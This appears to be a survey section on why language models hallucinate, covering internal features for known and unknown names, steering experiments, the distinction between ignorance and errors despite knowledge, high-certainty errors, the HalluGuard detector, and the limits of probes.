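*On the biology of a large language model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced circuits, which are groups of internal features that affect one another. One circuit distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones and determines whether Claude answers a factual question or responds that it doesn't know. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default, and answers only when something suppresses that default, such as a signal that the name is familiar. If that signal appears when Claude lacks the requested fact, Claude may invent an answer.

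Ferrando and colleagues found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones, across all four categories of names. The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

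A feature that goes with ignorance need not affect what the model does, so the researchers changed the features directly:

new activation = old activation + α × feature direction

Researchers tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost every question. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it refused slightly less often and invented facts about a nonexistent basketball player. They also edited the model's weights to stop it producing the unknown-name signal, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

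The first two interventions added a signal about twice as strong as the model's own activations, so they show what the features can do, not how much they normally contribute. The weight edit is better evidence of the features' normal role because it removed a signal instead of adding one.

These features also affected recall. When the unknown-name feature was stronger, the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a name attended less to that name, even if it was famous. The model could therefore have trouble recalling a stored fact if it wrongly marks a name as unfamiliar. Wrongly marking a name as familiar could lead it to answer without a stored fact.

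Even when a name is familiar, the model may not have stored the fact needed to answer the question. For example, it may have stored that somebody is a computer scientist but not the person's birthday. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that separated right from wrong answers when the model hadn't refused. The best one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

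### Ignorance or error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted the errors of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected six answers to each question, one at temperature zero and five at 0.5. If none was correct, they classified the error as ignorance. If all six were correct, they asked again with a different prompt and classified any wrong answer as an error made despite knowledge.

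One of the harmless new prompts told the model to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", and Llama 3.1 8B then changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Harmless prompts, including some with a persona or typing errors, led models to give wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. With prompts that began with three false answers, the range was 11% to 24%. The original prompts contained three worked examples and the prompts asking for truthfulness contained only one, so the instruction to be accurate may not have caused the change.

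The researchers then added another instruction to be factual, which corrected 9% to 51% of the errors despite knowledge, but only about 1% to 3% of those they attributed to ignorance. Part of this difference comes from how they chose the questions. A model that has answered a question correctly six times will probably do so again after almost any change of prompt, and one that has failed six times will probably fail again.

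They also trained a linear classifier to tell from the models' activations whether an answer was correct, wrong from ignorance or wrong despite knowledge. It was right about half the time with the milder prompts and 60% to 70% of the time with the false examples, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations contain some information about the type of error, but too little to classify a single answer reliably.

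### Wrong with high certainty

Measures of a model's certainty do not catch all the errors it makes despite knowing the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the study used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge fell on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

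In the base version of Mistral 7B, repeated sampling revealed some doubt that token probability missed. On one question set, 40% of these errors counted as certain by token probability, but only 20% by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. That advantage disappeared in the version trained to follow instructions, where the figures were 29% by token probability and 31% by semantic entropy.

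The instruction-tuned model was also more certain when it was wrong. About a fifth of its errors had a token probability of at least 0.9, whereas about a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5. Simhi and colleagues point out that changing the threshold to catch more of these errors would also reject more correct low-certainty answers.

High-certainty errors are unlikely to be random noise, because the same questions tended to produce them under different prompts. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty ones. Probes were more consistent, and they improved when Simhi and colleagues included more high-certainty errors in the probes' training examples.

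The researchers also tested whether their two categories differed by changing the models' activations. They subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, and added the difference while the model answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, and 5% to 7% of the errors the researchers attributed to ignorance. Some corrections in the second group may have been lucky guesses, but the change supplied no new facts, so some of the supposed ignorance was probably failed recall.

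### Knowledge that a probe finds and an answer doesn't show

Some researchers argue that a model's activations can contain more information than its answers express. *HACK* cites 2025 papers by Orgad and colleagues and by Gekhman and colleagues as evidence that probes can detect correct knowledge while the model is generating a wrong answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Slobodkin and colleagues found signs that models internally represent whether a question is answerable, even when they go on to invent an answer.

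Calderon and colleagues suggest another explanation for this "hidden knowledge". The model may be able to state the fact, but only in a context that resembles the one in which it learned it. If so, a better prompt could recover a fact that seemed accessible only through the activations.

If the knowledge is truly hidden, a probe should keep finding facts that no prompt can elicit, whereas if recall depends on context, the list of hidden facts should shrink as researchers try more prompts. The kind of probe also matters, because one that only rates supplied answers tests recognition rather than recall.

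### HalluGuard

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, tried to detect two sources of error with a single score. They represent each answer as a point in space, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. If u* is the correct answer, u is the model's answer and E[u] is the average of the answers it might give, then

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

A model's total error is at most the distance from the correct answer to the model's average answer, plus the distance from that average to the answer it gave. Zeng and colleagues call the first distance data-driven and attribute it to flawed or incomplete training. They call the second reasoning-driven and attribute it to instability while the model generates text. Their bound on the reasoning-driven part grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

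The inequality explains why sampling misses repeated errors. Ten samples can show how much the answers vary around their average, but not how far that average is from the truth.

The names "data-driven" and "reasoning-driven" are less convincing, because the split separates repeated errors from varying ones, not knowledge gaps from reasoning failures. DeepSeek-V3 probably gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai because it couldn't produce the real one, yet the variation between them would count as reasoning-driven. An arithmetic mistake that a model repeats every time would count as data-driven.

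The score is an approximation based on how sensitive the model is to small changes. One part of the score correlated more strongly with results on a reading test (0.84) than on a mathematics test (0.42), while the other correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.88) than with reading (0.39). This supports a link with types of task, but the researchers would need individual errors labelled by cause to show that the score can diagnose why they occur.

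HalluGuard was usually a better detector than the alternatives. The table gives AUROC for two open models on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. The researchers labelled answers either by their shared wording with a reference ("overlap") or by using a language model ("grader").

| Method | QwQ-32B, overlap | QwQ-32B, grader | Mistral 7B, overlap | Mistral 7B, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
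| HalluGuard | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Inside (activations) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities) | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT (repeated answers) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Every method scored lower with the grader, and HalluGuard's lead over Inside on Mistral almost disappeared. Semantic entropy's score with the grader was barely better than guessing and far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for questions without documents. A detector's score therefore depends heavily on the task and on how answers are graded.

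### What a probe may have learned

A probe can succeed without detecting what the model knows. In the experiment by Simhi and colleagues, for example, the questions in the ignorance category were probably about more obscure subjects, so a classifier could separate them from the others by recognising obscurity, even if the activations contained no information about the particular fact. With enough training examples, a powerful probe could also learn to solve the task itself.

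Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on randomly reassigned labels, or by testing it on known and unknown facts that are equally popular and about similar subjects. Interventions such as those by Ferrando and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because changing the feature changed the model's behaviour. Calderon and colleagues regard it as an open question how reliably internal measures show that a model has stored a fact, and tested behaviour instead.

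A probe may also fail on new material. Farquhar and colleagues' classifier, trained on activations, did noticeably worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. Simhi and colleagues' classifiers lost only about five percentage points when the prompt style changed, but that is a smaller change than a new set of questions. The questions that models got wrong despite knowing the answer also differed largely from model to model, so a probe may need new training examples for each one.

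Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, but they can sample repeated answers, or run an answer through an open model and measure how uncertain that model is about the text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the second method measures the open model's uncertainty rather than that of the model that wrote the answer.

### Where internal and behavioural tests disagree

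Semantic entropy and WikiProfile can lead to different conclusions about the same replies. A model that names Oasis in six of ten answers would pass WikiProfile's majority threshold for that question, but its semantic entropy of 0.90 might still lead a cautious system to withhold the answer. Both results could be right, because a model can encode a fact without recalling it reliably enough for its answer to be used.

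The disagreement about ignorance is more serious. Simhi and colleagues inferred ignorance from six failures on a direct question, but WikiProfile found many facts that models could produce after a Wikipedia passage but not when asked directly. By WikiProfile's standard, some of the errors they attribute to ignorance in *HACK* would therefore be recall failures. Giving the same models suitable passages for those questions would show how many of the errors are recall failures and provide better labels for training a probe.

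Internal measurements could explain results that behaviour alone can't. TrapQA, for example, couldn't show why models that answered both probes correctly still chose the wrong scientist. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes its shortcut account as an interpretation rather than an observed internal process. In an open model, researchers could check whether features for the decisive fact become active while the model is choosing. If they stay inactive, the model has failed to recall the fact at that moment, but if they are active and the choice is still wrong, the model has used the fact incorrectly.
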